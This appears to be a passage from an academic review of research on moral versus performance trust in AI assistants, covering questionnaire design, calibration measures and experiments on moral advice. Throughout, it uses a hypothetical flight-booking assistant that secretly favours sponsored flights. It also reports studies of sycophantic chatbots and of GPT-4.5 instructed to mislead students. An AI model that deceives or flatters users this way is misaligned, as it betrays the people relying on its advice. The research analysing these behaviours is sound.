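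Calling a smarter AI more "moral" could mean that it understands moral rules better, which would be a fairly sensible inference, or that it cares more about following them. Myers and Everett separated these as moral competence and moral motivation. They measured moral motivation with questions about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair, so it is closer to moral trust than moral competence is. They also told people to treat intelligence purely as the ability to achieve goals, whatever those goals are.

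Even under this definition, people expected an AI that became more intelligent to become more morally motivated. Its rating for moral motivation rose by 1.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.56 for a person. In a final experiment, 365 people directly rated how much the breakthrough would change each quality. For the AI, they expected a large increase in moral competence (d = 1.25) and a somewhat smaller one in moral motivation (d = 0.92).

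In the final experiment, people expected greater intelligence to make the AI both more trustworthy and more dangerous. A simple halo effect does not explain all of the results, because it would have made the AI look better in every way, and so less dangerous. People seem to have had more specific ideas about what intelligence changes.

The design did encourage people to infer one quality from the other, however. Some of the instructions asked what people expected OmegaAI to be like "given" its high intelligence but gave no information about its morals, so people had to guess from what they did know. If they knew that a brilliant assistant secretly took commissions, they might rate its morals very low, and its intelligence might not raise that rating at all. One of the earlier pilot studies had a more basic problem. It demonstrated the AI's intelligence with a breakthrough in vaccine research,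 which also made the AI look beneficial.

The participants lived in the United Kingdom, and the researchers collected the data in 2023 (Everett, 2026, *Experimental Studies on Perceptions of AI Intelligence and Morality, 2022-2025*). People have since had much more experience of capable AI systems, including ones that behave badly, so they may now link intelligence and morals more or less strongly.

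Myers and Everett accept that the inference may be roughly right for many current systems, since more capable models also tend to match human moral judgments better. They attribute this mainly to deliberate safety training. People who attribute it to intelligence itself could badly misjudge a powerful model whose developers had skipped that training.

### Moral trust can fall alone, but performance trust may not

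Liu and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that learning about a system's origin can lower moral trust while barely changing performance trust. The evidence is less clear when people learn about a system's conduct. People trusted the performance of Ullman and Malle's robot somewhat less when it disregarded procedures, and OmegaAI seemed more intelligent once it became more moral. Bad conduct probably damages performance trust only if it gives people a reason to expect worse work. For example, recommending a flight because it is sponsored is both disloyal and bad advice, but selling a customer's data need not affect the quality of the advice.

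The evidence that performance trust can change without moral trust is much weaker. None of these experiments shows performance trust changing while moral trust stays within a narrow range. Changes in a robot's reliability affected both moral subscales, and people expected a more intelligent AI to have better motives. In the laboratory study by Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, failures of competence affected performance trust, but showing that they did not affect moral trust would require an equivalence test on the moral score.

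Vague information about competence may be part of the reason. People could take "extremely high in intelligence" to imply wisdom or good judgment, but they can infer little about motives from "gets one fare in five wrong." The extra functions in Mao and colleagues' Reddit assistant did not reliably change any trust rating, so that study could not test spillover either way. A better experiment would give people real tasks with a language-model assistant whose error rate and loyalty the researchers control separately. Myers and Everett also recommend varying the two qualities together, though for intelligence and morality in general.

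If competence still raises moral trust when people can see how an assistant treats them, the assistant's moral trust score will rise with each more capable version. A company could then release a smarter model that favours sponsors as often as the old one did, and find that customers think the new one is more honest.

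## Asking moral questions about a machine

The experiments so far all depended on people being willing to rate a machine's honesty or goodwill. Some philosophers think such ratings make no sense, which raises doubts about what a moral trust score means. Some respondents agree and decline to answer, so the score describes only the people who did answer.

### The philosophical objection

The objection has two premises and a conclusion:

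1. Trusting someone is more than relying on them. It presupposes that they have motives or commitments, such as goodwill towards you or a promise they mean to keep.
2. Machines have no motives or commitments.
3. So nobody can really trust a machine, and a questionnaire that asks how sincere a machine is records a confusion.

The first premise draws on ordinary reactions to being let down. A friend who promises to hold a ladder and then wanders off betrays the person climbing it, but a chair that collapses doesn't betray the person sitting on it, even if they are hurt and annoyed. Philosophers disagree about what trust adds to reliance. Dorsch and Deroy (2025), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, list four candidates from the literature: sensitivity to reasons, goodwill, treating the other person's interests as one's own, and emotional sensitivity to moral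 values. They think today's machines are nowhere near having any of these.

*(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion from the function of trust. People are vulnerable to one another, and trust helps them cope when the trusted party can respond to being trusted. For example, a babysitter may take extra care because the parents are counting on them. Animals and institutions could respond this way too, so the trusted party need not be human. The argument does exclude narrow AI, and the paper recommends trusting those who can respond to our trust and be held responsible for it.

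The second premise is easier to dispute for a language model than for a chair. A chatbot may change its recommendation when a customer mentions having little money left, though a sceptic would say it is just processing another input. Chen (2021) distinguishes several kinds of sceptic, including those who think we only rely on AI and those who deny that it has intentionality, meaning mental states that are about something. Chen answers them partly by proposing an account of intentionality.

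In *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, Viehoff (2023) treats the dispute as a matter of conceptual engineering, that is, of deciding which concept of trust would serve us best. Viehoff argues that the case against extending trust to machines is not decisive. One practical reason to extend it is that people also need a way to express distrust. A customer who learns of the hidden commissions can't accurately call the flight-booking assistant unreliable if all its prices were right.

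### What people mean by their ratings

Even if the objection is sound, a moral trust score can still be useful because it measures people's beliefs about a machine rather than the machine itself. Researchers can survey how many people think their house is haunted even if ghosts don't exist. If many people wrongly think that an assistant cares about their interests, researchers have even more reason to measure that belief.

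This reply works only if people mean their answers more or less literally. Someone who calls a car "stubborn" doesn't believe it has a will, and someone who calls a chatbot "sincere" might mean only that it sounds natural.

Everett and colleagues cite a preprint by Landes, Claessens and Everett (2026) as evidence that people see AI as something they can trust. Participants found "I trust the AI" a natural and sensible sentence, but rejected the same sentence about the moon or the number five. By itself, this is weak evidence of moral trust. The moon and the number five perform no task for anyone, whereas people readily say they trust their brakes, meaning that the brakes work. Comparing AI with brakes would be more informative, especially if the comparison included sentences such as "I feel betrayed by it". The preprint's other finding, which suggests that people think AI can have good intentions,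 is more relevant.

Other people trust AI on moral matters because they think it has no intentions. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports a study of 302 people who considered AI either for ensuring compliance with moral rules or for making moral decisions. Preference for AI averaged 46.9 for compliance and 34.5 for decisions, a difference of 0.34 standard deviations. In explaining their views, participants commonly said that AI has no ulterior motives, and they said this more often when considering compliance.

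For these participants, the objection's second premise is a reason to trust a machine. They expect it to treat people fairly because it has nothing to gain, which is different from expecting it to care about them. Such a person could, without contradiction, rate an assistant 6 out of 7 for "truthful" and say that "has goodwill" doesn't apply. They could also trust the assistant too much, because it can serve a company's motives without having any of its own.

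Following a language model's advice doesn't seem to depend on thinking that it has an inner life. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, 410 people rated a model's consciousness and other mental states, then could revise their decisions after seeing its advice. Those who thought the model more intelligent took more of its advice, while those who attributed more subjective experience to it took less. The study also found strong evidence against a positive correlation between perceived consciousness and taking advice. A sceptic could cite these results, because following a system that seems intelligent looks like reliance based on performance trust. However, the study measured only advice-taking, so it doesn't show whether people who deny that a model has feelings would also refuse to call it honest.

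### When people say the words do not fit

The most direct evidence on whether respondents find moral questions meaningful comes from *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?*, a 2021 paper by Meia Chita-Tegmark and colleagues. In their first study, they presented people with a non-humanoid robot and a fire evacuation. Participants could mark a statement as not applicable either to this robot or to robots in general. They did so for several statements, including "This robot is principled".

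When the second study presented a humanoid robot playing a game, the frequency of "not applicable" answers changed, even for statements that people had marked as not applicable to robots in general. Many people who decline a moral item are probably judging whether the word suits the situation, since a firm view that no robot can have principles should not change with the robot and task. The robot's appearance and task changed together, so the comparison does not show which of them mattered.

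Chita-Tegmark and colleagues found that overall trust scores were robust to the "not applicable" answers, but warned that researchers could misinterpret those scores. An overall score that includes many performance items could stay much the same even if scores on the moral items changed a lot, so researchers who report moral trust separately can't assume that score is equally robust.

Malle and Ullman report that simpler robots routinely receive more "Does Not Fit" answers on the MDMT, especially on the moral subscales. They see the option as a way for respondents to decline a question they find absurd, such as one about the ethical integrity of a convolutional net (a type of neural network often used to classify images). Without it, respondents have to give what Ullman and Malle call a "forced and possibly meaningless rating".

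Comparable counts for chatbots are hard to find, although researchers do ask people to rate chatbots on moral items. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) used ten items from version 2 of the MDMT. The six moral items were "is moral", "has integrity", "is truthful", "is genuine", "is considerate" and "has goodwill". Participants' moral trust in the AI model differed across the conflict scenarios they considered (p = .034), while their performance trust did not differ significantly. This suggests that people weren't just giving every chatbot a standard moral rating for machines, but the evidence is weak because the researchers compared several outcomes across the scenarios, and one such result could easily arise by chance.

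These six items also seem to differ in how much of a mind they require. A single sentence can be truthful, but goodwill is hard to imagine without some concern for another person. Researchers should therefore count "Does Not Fit" answers for each item as well as for the whole moral scale.

The number of "Does Not Fit" answers may also depend on how researchers introduce the system. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 people to watch short videos about language models. Presenting the models as companions led people to attribute more mental capacities to them. This might also make moral words seem more applicable, so two studies of the same chatbot could get different counts just because they described it differently.

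### How missing answers can distort a moral score

Suppose 100 people rate an assistant on the MDMT's moral items, from 0 to 7. Sixty give it a 5 on every item, and the other 40 choose "Does Not Fit" throughout. The reported average excludes those 40, so it is 5.0.

If the 40 would have answered 2, the average for everyone would be

(60 × 5 + 40 × 2) / 100 = 3.8.

More generally, if a share d of people choose "Does Not Fit", the average for everyone is (1 − d)m + dx. Here m is the average among those who answered, and x is what the others would have answered on average. Researchers know d and m but not x:

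| Average answer the 40 would have given | Average for all 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 3.8 |
| 3.5 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 5.0 |
| 7 | 5.8 |

The true figure could be anywhere from 3.0 to 5.8. The width of this range is seven times d, the proportion of people who choose "Does Not Fit", so it shrinks to 0.35 points if only 5% choose that option.

The 40 may also have no hidden rating to estimate. If they think sincerity is no more relevant to software than to a chair, 5.0 is a correct average for the people who find the question meaningful, but reporting it as the public's moral trust in the assistant would still be wrong.

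Comparisons between systems can go wrong even when nobody's opinion changes. Suppose the company gives the assistant a name and a friendly personality, and the 40 now feel able to rate it. They give it a 2, while the other 60 still give it a 5. The reported average falls from 5.0 to 3.8 only because the 40 are now included, but the company might conclude that the friendly version seems less honest.

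The gap between performance trust and moral trust can be misleading for the same reason. Suppose the 60 people who answered the moral items rate the assistant's performance at 6, and the 40 who declined rate it at 4. Average performance trust across all 100 people is then 5.2, which is 0.2 points above the average moral score of 5. Among the 60 who gave both ratings, the gap is 1 point.

A clear report of the original result would read: "Sixty of 100 people rated the assistant's morals, with an average of 5.0. Forty said the words did not fit. Depending on how they would have answered, the average for all 100 could be between 3.0 and 5.8." Researchers should also calculate any gap between the two kinds of trust using only people who gave both ratings. They should say how many moral items a person had to answer to receive a moral score, since otherwise one person's score might be an average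 of twelve ratings and another's a single rating.

Experiments should treat "Does Not Fit" answers as an outcome. Learning that an assistant takes secret commissions may convince some people that it is the kind of thing that can be dishonest, so more of them will rate it instead of choosing "Does Not Fit". The people who give ratings in each condition will then no longer be comparable, even though the researchers assigned everyone at random. If the share of "Does Not Fit" answers differs much between conditions, researchers should calculate the range of possible averages for each condition and check whether their conclusion holds across those ranges.

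It would also help to know why people decline. A respondent might choose "Does Not Fit" because they think no machine can be sincere, because they think this one is too simple, or because they don't know. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues' two options distinguish the first two reasons, and a "Don't know" option would identify the third. Researchers could then ask everyone who declined what rating they would give if they had to choose one. These forced ratings belong in a separate analysis, since some may be guesses.

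### Whose morals are being rated

A customer can accept the philosophical objection and still be angry about the hidden commissions, but on this view the customer should be angry at the company that set up the assistant. Everett and colleagues discuss critics who warn that calling AI trustworthy can shift responsibility from developers to their systems, which some call "agency laundering".

Everett and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people doing a simulated drone-strike task felt less responsible for their decisions when an AI assisted them. This shows that people using AI may excuse themselves, but not that they also excuse its developers.

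Existing questionnaires differ in whose qualities they ask about. These examples come from the scales that Everett and colleagues reviewed:

| Wording | Whose qualities it describes |
|---|---|
| "The developers are trustworthy" | The developers' |
| The system "is sincere" | The system's |
| The system "will act in my best interest" | The system's, though people may be thinking of the company |
| The system "was designed to be responsible" | Unclear: the designers' aims or the system's conduct |
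| The AI "is made by a reputable institution" | The institution's |

The statement about responsible design is particularly hard to interpret. Someone might agree with it because the developers meant well, even if they think the finished system treats people badly. Averaging the responses to this statement and "is sincere" would hide which of the two the respondent doubted.

With a language-model assistant there are often two companies to consider. The company that tells a flight-booking chatbot to favour sponsors need not be the company that trained the model. A questionnaire could therefore use a separate statement for each party:

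- "The assistant tells me when a recommendation is sponsored."
- "The travel company set up the assistant to serve its customers' interests."
- "The company that trained the model tries to stop it from misleading people."

The statement about the assistant describes its conduct, so even someone who denies that machines have motives can answer it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) includes a similar question about how objective a chatbot's responses seemed in the conversation. But users can answer questions about conduct only from what they have been able to observe. A customer who never noticed the sponsorship can't say whether the assistant would disclose it.

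Wording questions separately for the assistant and the company doesn't guarantee that people will judge the two separately, so researchers would need to test whether they do. They could tell all participants that the travel company had instructed the assistant to promote sponsored flights, then show half of them the assistant complying and the other half the assistant recommending the best flight anyway. If people distinguish the assistant from the company, both halves should give the company a low moral score, but only those who saw the assistant comply should give the assistant a low one. If both halves rate the assistant equally low, they are probably rating the company when asked about the assistant.

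### Calling a system "reliable" or "trustworthy"

Many of the philosophers who object to trust in machines would prefer to call AI "reliable". If the word "trustworthy" leads people to think of a machine as a moral agent, it could affect whom they blame and how they answer a trust questionnaire.

Dorsch and Deroy tested this with 478 people recruited online in June 2024. Half read guidelines for "trustworthy AI" and the other half for "reliable AI". Everyone then judged three scenarios about AI that assists drivers and rated eight statements about such technology. The researchers had predicted that people in the "trustworthy" group would hold the AI less accountable and blame it less.

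Neither prediction held. Accountability ratings averaged 3.47 in the "trustworthy" group and 3.53 in the "reliable" group, and blame ratings averaged 3.50 and 3.52. Given the confidence intervals, the "trustworthy" label is unlikely to have lowered accountability by more than 0.18 points on the five-point scale, or blame by more than 0.14. The groups did not differ significantly in their confidence in driving with the AI, or in learning to drive with it, either.

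The "trustworthy" label made people more likely to agree that automotive AI technologies "care about our well-being" (p = .003). The published interval implies that the odds of a more favourable answer were roughly 1.6 times as high in the "trustworthy" group. Ratings of competence hardly changed (p = .795). People in this group also expected the technology to be easier to learn (p = .048). After a correction for testing eight statements, the well-being result would still be significant, but the ease-of-learning result would not.

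This result only partly fits the pattern of moral trust changing while performance trust stays the same, because responses to two other statements with moral content did not change significantly. One was about whether the technology abuses its advantage over users, and the other about whether it can serve their best interests. The "trustworthy" group also read in the guidelines that such AI "should care about ethical norms". As Dorsch and Deroy acknowledge, this wording could explain why participants then agreed that the AI cares. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the word "trustworthy" from the effect of the definition that came with it.

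*From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) asked 954 people which of two fictitious systems they would be more likely to trust. Overall, they were no more likely to choose a system described in human-like language than one described more plainly. Each choice reflected overall trust, so a loss in perceived competence could have cancelled out a gain in perceived goodwill.

Dorsch and Deroy conclude that developers and policymakers could talk about reliability instead of trustworthiness without losing anything. Their results support this for driver assistance, but they recommend further tests on systems that seem less like tools, such as chatbots and care robots. Researchers who measure moral trust should keep words such as "care" and "trustworthy" out of the introductions respondents read, because respondents may simply repeat them.

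## Whether calibration studies of AI assistants mix the two kinds of trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches how much trust a system deserves. To measure calibration, researchers therefore need both people's trust ratings and a standard for deserved trust. For AI assistants, that standard is usually how often the assistant's answers are correct.

### Three measures and one standard

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect output from an AI and under-reliance as rejecting correct output. Researchers can express both as proportions:

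over-reliance = wrong answers accepted / wrong answers given

under-reliance = right answers rejected / right answers given

Suppose the flight-booking assistant answers 100 questions about fares and gets 80 right. A customer accepts 72 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones. Under-reliance is the share of right answers the customer rejects, 8/80 or 10%, and over-reliance is the share of wrong answers the customer accepts, 15/20 or 75%.

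A third measure compares stated trust with accuracy. If people expect the assistant to be right 95% of the time but it is right only 80% of the time, they trust it too much. The comparison is harder with a seven-point trust rating, because nobody has established which rating is appropriate for 80% accuracy. Researchers can still check whether ratings rise when accuracy does.

Schlicker, Baum and colleagues complain in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (2025) that researchers define and measure calibration inconsistently, and cite a 2023 survey on the subject by Wischnewski and colleagues. Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed similar work in 2024 under the name "appropriate trust". Studies of language models often focus on factual errors. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), for example, researchers asked 192 people how a model's plausible but false answers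 had affected their trust.

All three measures judge the assistant only by whether it is correct. If it quotes the correct fare for a sponsored flight but leaves out a cheaper one, they classify the customer as well calibrated for believing the fare. Researchers could instead score the recommendation and count the sponsored flight as a wrong answer. This would lower the assistant's accuracy score, but the score would not distinguish disloyalty from accidentally missing the cheaper flight.

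### Wrong answers from an assistant told to mislead

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with an adviser. In the first experiment, the adviser was GPT-4.5, which the researchers instructed to argue for particular answers, whether right or wrong. In the first four discussions, it was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer. The students learned the correct answer after each discussion.

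On the fifth question, students adopted the adviser's answer 82% of the time when it was wrong and 76% of the time when it was right, so over-reliance was 82% and under-reliance was 24%. More students followed an adviser that had always been right (95%) than one that had always been wrong (61%). In a second experiment, where students never learned the correct answers, these figures were 90% and 89%.

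The fifth question in those experiments was one the student felt unsure about. In a third experiment, it was the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Among students who were told the correct answers as they went, 67% switched to the wrong answer when the adviser had a perfect record, and 21% did when it had always been wrong. Among students who were not told, the figures were 38% and 48%, which did not differ significantly.

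The students in the 67% group were the most over-reliant by the usual measure. But they had seen the adviser get the first four questions right, so trusting it on the fifth was fairly reasonable. They judged its record soundly and went wrong because it began to mislead them. An over-reliance score can't distinguish these students from people who ignore a bad record.

The students could tell that an adviser was often wrong, but not why. In the first experiment, they rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how often it had been wrong. The average was 3.0 for the adviser that had always been right and 5.6 for the one that had always been wrong. They also rated how likely it was that the errors were mistakes and that someone had intentionally instructed the adviser to argue for wrong answers. For the adviser that had always been wrong, these ratings were almost equal, at 5.7 and 5.9. GPT-4.5 could have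 answered the questions correctly, so only the second explanation was true. Jones and colleagues conclude that people are poor at distinguishing ignorance from malice.

The averages don't show that each student was unsure, because some may have been certain the advice was a mistake and others certain it was deceit. The question about deceit is also as much about whoever gave the instructions as about the adviser. Still, these ratings contain information about moral trust that the over-reliance figures lack.

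### Leaving moral trust out or blending it in

A calibration study can go wrong by leaving out moral trust. Researchers may compare reliance or performance ratings with accuracy and call the result calibrated "trust". This is mainly a labelling problem, because the result is still valid for performance trust and researchers can add a moral measure in a later study.

Researchers may instead combine the two kinds of trust into one score. This is worse, because nobody can separate them afterwards if the study recorded only a single answer.

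Suppose an assistant deserves 4 out of 7 for performance and 4 for morals, and its users give it 6 and 2. The average rating is 4 and the average it deserves is 4, so trust looks perfectly calibrated. In fact, users overrate its performance by 2 points and underrate its morals by 2. The error in the average is

((performance rating − deserved performance) + (moral rating − deserved morals)) / 2

which is zero whenever the two errors are equal and opposite. Other users of the same assistant could produce these results:

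| Users' ratings (performance, morals) | Performance error | Moral error | Error in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| 2, 6 | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| 4, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6, 4 | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| 6, 6 | +2 | +2 | +2 |

The first three groups have the same average, but only the users who give 4 and 4 need no help. The other two groups need different kinds of help. Users who give 6 and 2 may accept wrong fares without checking but refuse to let the assistant store their card details. Users who give 2 and 6 may check every fare but never wonder whether a recommendation is sponsored.

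The result also depends on how many items of each kind the questionnaire has. If someone averaged all 20 items of the MDMT's second version, ratings of 6 for performance and 2 for morals would give (8 × 6 + 12 × 2) / 20 = 3.6. The same users would now seem to trust the assistant slightly too little.

A worse error occurs when researchers compare a blended score with accuracy alone. Suppose the flight-booking assistant deserves 6 for performance and 2 for morals, and a customer gives it exactly those ratings. The customer's average is 4, which is 2 points below the 6 that the assistant's accuracy deserves, so the customer appears to trust it too little. A company that acted on this result would try to raise the customer's trust, even though both ratings were correct.

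These examples assume that someone knows what moral score an assistant deserves, which is much harder to establish than its accuracy.

### What eight recent studies measured

Eight studies from 2025 and 2026 show how researchers handle the two kinds of trust in practice. They include the experiments by Jones and colleagues. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied how warm and how competent a chatbot was. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested whether moral advice from a language model changes people's minds.

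The other four studies concern sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them whatever they say. Two, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* and *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, used the MDMT. The other two are *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) and *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025).

| Study | Trust items | Behaviour or influence measured | Standard of comparison |
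|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | How reliable, likeable, persuasive and often wrong the adviser was; mistakes or deceit | Adopting the adviser's answer | The correct answer |
| Kadambi and colleagues | One question: "To what extent do you trust this AI?" | None | Versions with other levels of warmth and competence |
| Bouyzourn and Birch | One overall rating, with seven possible influences on it | None, apart from reported use | The same students' other answers |
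| *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* | One trust score, with respect and satisfaction separate | Number of exchanges | Other personas of the AI |
| *Be Friendly, Not Friends* | Trust, with authenticity separate | Strengthening of users' own beliefs | Versions that agreed or flattered less |
| *Sycophantic AI* | Separate performance and moral scores | Intentions to repair a conflict and to use the AI again | A version that was not sycophantic |
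| *Warning labels* | Separate performance and moral scores | Feeling in the right; intentions to repair the conflict and to return | The same chatbot without a label |
| Landes and colleagues | Trustworthiness, reliability and quality of advice | Change in moral judgments | A human adviser; a better or worse AI |

Only Jones and colleagues compared how much users relied on the assistant with how much reliance it deserved, which they judged by its correctness. The two studies that scored moral trust separately compared groups of users, so they can show that moral trust rose or fell but not whether it was too high. None of the eight studies therefore measures how well calibrated moral trust is. The eight studies are not a random sample of the field, so they can't show how common each fault is.

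The survey by Bouyzourn and Birch blends the two kinds of trust most clearly. They defined trust in ChatGPT as "calibrated reliance" but measured neither reliance nor accuracy. The strongest predictors of their single trust rating were ChatGPT's perceived expertise and the ethical risks that students associated with it, so the rating reflected both performance and moral concerns. Frequent users rated their trust at 3.43 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.85 for infrequent users. These figures don't show whether frequent users thought ChatGPT more capable, more ethical, or both.

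The same problem makes one result in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* hard to interpret. Users' trust scores for an objective persona were 0.52 lower than for the baseline AI, after adjustment. They may have thought it was less accurate, or that it cared less about them because it didn't take their side. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* measured authenticity separately, which helps explain its trust results. Adapting its opinions to the user's raised trust in an assistant with a neutral tone, but if the assistant also constantly complimented the user, adapting its opinions made it seem less authentic and lowered trust.

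In the live-chat experiment of *Sycophantic AI*, the sycophantic version scored 8% higher on performance trust and 9% higher on moral trust than the other version. Because the differences were similar, averaging the two scores would have hidden little here. But the sycophantic version did nothing to earn its higher moral score, since it took the user's side regardless of what the user had done. Even without a number for how much moral trust it deserved, the difference in moral trust appears to go in the wrong direction.

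### Competence, warmth and a single trust rating

The experiment by Kadambi and colleagues shows what people mostly have in mind when they answer a single question about trust. Fifty-eight people discussed topics such as biology or relationships with a chatbot based on Gemini 2.0. The researchers prompted it to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, in all nine combinations. After every two exchanges, participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 7.

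Raising competence two steps, from minimal to maximal, increased trust by 2.31 points, while the same change in warmth increased it by 0.60. The comparison was fair because participants noticed both changes about equally. Raising competence increased perceived competence by 2.97 points, and raising warmth increased perceived warmth by 2.83.

Even the small effect of warmth may have come partly from perceived competence, because the warmest versions also seemed 0.40 points more competent than the coldest. If a 2.97-point increase in perceived competence raises trust by 2.31 points, a 0.40-point increase would raise it by about 0.31, half the effect of warmth.

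Another 57 people talked to versions of the chatbot that varied in empathy. When the chatbot seemed to understand the user's perspective, trust rose by about half a point and people also rated it as more competent. Seeming to share the user's feelings had no detectable effect on either rating.

A single trust rating therefore mostly records performance trust, at least when people have no reason to doubt the assistant's honesty. Warmth differs from morality, however, and the researchers never gave participants a chatbot that lied or served a sponsor. When McGrath and colleagues told people that a system had low integrity, a single trust score fell sharply. The same question can measure mainly performance trust in a study about biology and partly moral trust in a study about hidden commissions, so researchers should not compare the two scores as if they measured the same thing.

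Most of the effect of competence also came from making a very poor chatbot adequate. Trust rose by 1.97 points between minimal and medium competence, but by only 0.34 between medium and maximal. A difference in competence may affect trust ratings much less when people choose between assistants that are all fairly capable.

### Following advice from an adviser one distrusts

Some researchers avoid questionnaires and treat reliance as the real evidence of trust. Jones and colleagues sometimes use "trust" to mean the share of students who adopted the adviser's answer. Studies of moral advice show why this can mislead.

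*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 participants, who said they would rather not get moral advice from a machine. Even those who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with it more often in future than with a human adviser.

Yet people's judgments move towards the AI's advice. In the first study by Landes and colleagues, 189 people read advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle as promised or to a stranger who would pay $100 more. GPT-4o had written all the advice, but half the participants thought it came from a human with a doctorate in philosophy. The supposed human got higher ratings for reliability and, when the advice was altruistic, for trustworthiness. Selfish and altruistic advice led to judgments about 13 points apart on a 100-point scale, and this gap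 did not differ significantly between the supposed human and the AI.

With 189 people, that is weak evidence that the two were equally persuasive. Calculated from the published figures, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 13 points in one direction to 9 in the other, which is about as large as the effect of the advice itself. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), which Everett and colleagues cite, found the same gap between trust and influence among 6,896 people in 12 countries.

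In a second study by Landes and colleagues, 490 people first asked an AI adviser questions of their own. The researchers had instructed the adviser to give half of them useless advice. For example, when asked how to deal with teammates who don't do their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the quality of the useless advice at −33 and the useful advice at 38. Both groups then received the same sensible advice about a moral dilemma from their adviser, and the two groups' judgments shifted by a similar amount.

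One explanation is that people ignored the source and judged the advice on its merits, which would be good, but a third study suggests they were less careful. In that study, a recommendation with good reasons was no more persuasive than one with no reasons, though absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to any response that seems good enough.

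Reliance is no better as a measure of performance trust. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, students thought the consistently wrong adviser had made more errors than the consistently right one (4.0 versus 3.0 out of 7), but they followed both about equally often. Flattery was the strategy most associated with an adviser's success, though it is no evidence that an answer is correct.

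A survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, cited in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, found that 66% of employees use a language model's output without checking it. Some of them may trust the model completely, and others may not have time to check.

Trust ratings can also change without a change in the chatbot's influence. In the *Warning labels* experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a sycophantic chatbot. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered moral trust by 0.18 standard deviations and performance trust by 0.11. The banner had no significant effect on how strongly people felt they were in the right or on whether they intended to repair the conflict.

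This is suggestive, but the drop in moral trust was small. The 95% confidence interval for feeling in the right includes a drop of up to 0.19, so influence could have fallen as much as moral trust did. The experiment shows that a label can change ratings without a clear change in influence, but it doesn't rule out that moral trust affects influence.

### When accuracy is the right standard

For narrow tools, where performance items are usually enough, accuracy is also the right standard. A biologist who uses a program to count cells wants the right number, and so does the program's maker. Everett and colleagues accept that a focus on performance may have made sense for early AI with limited functions. They also cite a meta-analysis in which a system's performance predicted trust more strongly for algorithms and automated vehicles than for chatbots and social robots.

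A defender of accuracy could extend this argument to assistants with a conflict of interest. If bad motives matter because they lead to bad advice, a good enough test of the advice will detect them. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the students came to rely less on an adviser that misled them, even though they hadn't worked out that it was misleading them deliberately. Feedback had a similar effect in the third experiment when the adviser was just a line of text stating an answer, with 25% following it after a perfect record and 6% after a consistently wrong one. People can learn how often a source is right without forming any opinion of its honesty.

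Customers may need to treat two equally accurate assistants differently. Suppose both recommend the best flight on 80 of 100 routes. One makes its 20 errors at random, while the other makes them on the 20 routes where an airline pays a commission. Customers who accept every recommendation over-rely on both equally. To catch the errors, they need to check every route with the first assistant, but only the 20 commission routes with the second if they know about the commissions. They should also expect the second assistant to make more errors if more airlines start paying.

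Accuracy is also no help when a question has no agreed answer. The two MDMT studies concerned quarrels between people, and Landes and colleagues used moral dilemmas, so researchers could not simply count wrong answers in any of these studies. People can still ask whether an adviser in such a case is being honest or just telling them what they want to hear.

### How people work out what a system deserves

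Schlicker and colleagues offer a model of how people get from a system's actual trustworthiness to their own judgment of it. They adapted it from psychological theories of how people judge one another. An observer can't see whether a stranger is extraverted, for example, but can notice that the stranger talks a lot and dresses colourfully. In the same way, people judge an AI from cues, and the accuracy of their judgment depends on four things. The model doesn't separate performance from morals, but it is easy to apply to each in turn:

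| What an accurate judgment needs | Are the assistant's fares correct? | Is the assistant loyal to the customer? |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance: the cue reflects the quality | The price at checkout | The commission an airline pays |
| Availability: people have access to the cue | Every booking shows it | The company keeps it secret |
| Detection: the person notices the cue | The customer compares it with the fare quoted | The customer sees one airline always come first |
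| Utilisation: the person interprets it correctly | The customer trusts the fares less after an error | The customer suspects sponsorship, not a good airline |

The model helps to explain the results of Jones and colleagues. Telling students the correct answer gave them a relevant cue about performance, and their reliance began to follow the adviser's record. They did not learn why the adviser was wrong, so they still could not distinguish mistakes from deceit. Everyone notices a friendly tone, but it is not a relevant cue to morals, because a disloyal assistant can be just as friendly as a loyal one.

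The model also has a second level, where judgments spread from one person or organisation to another. For example, a certification body tests a system and publishes a label, which users take as a cue. If the body tested only accuracy but called the system "trustworthy", users might raise their moral trust as well, without any evidence about the system's morals.

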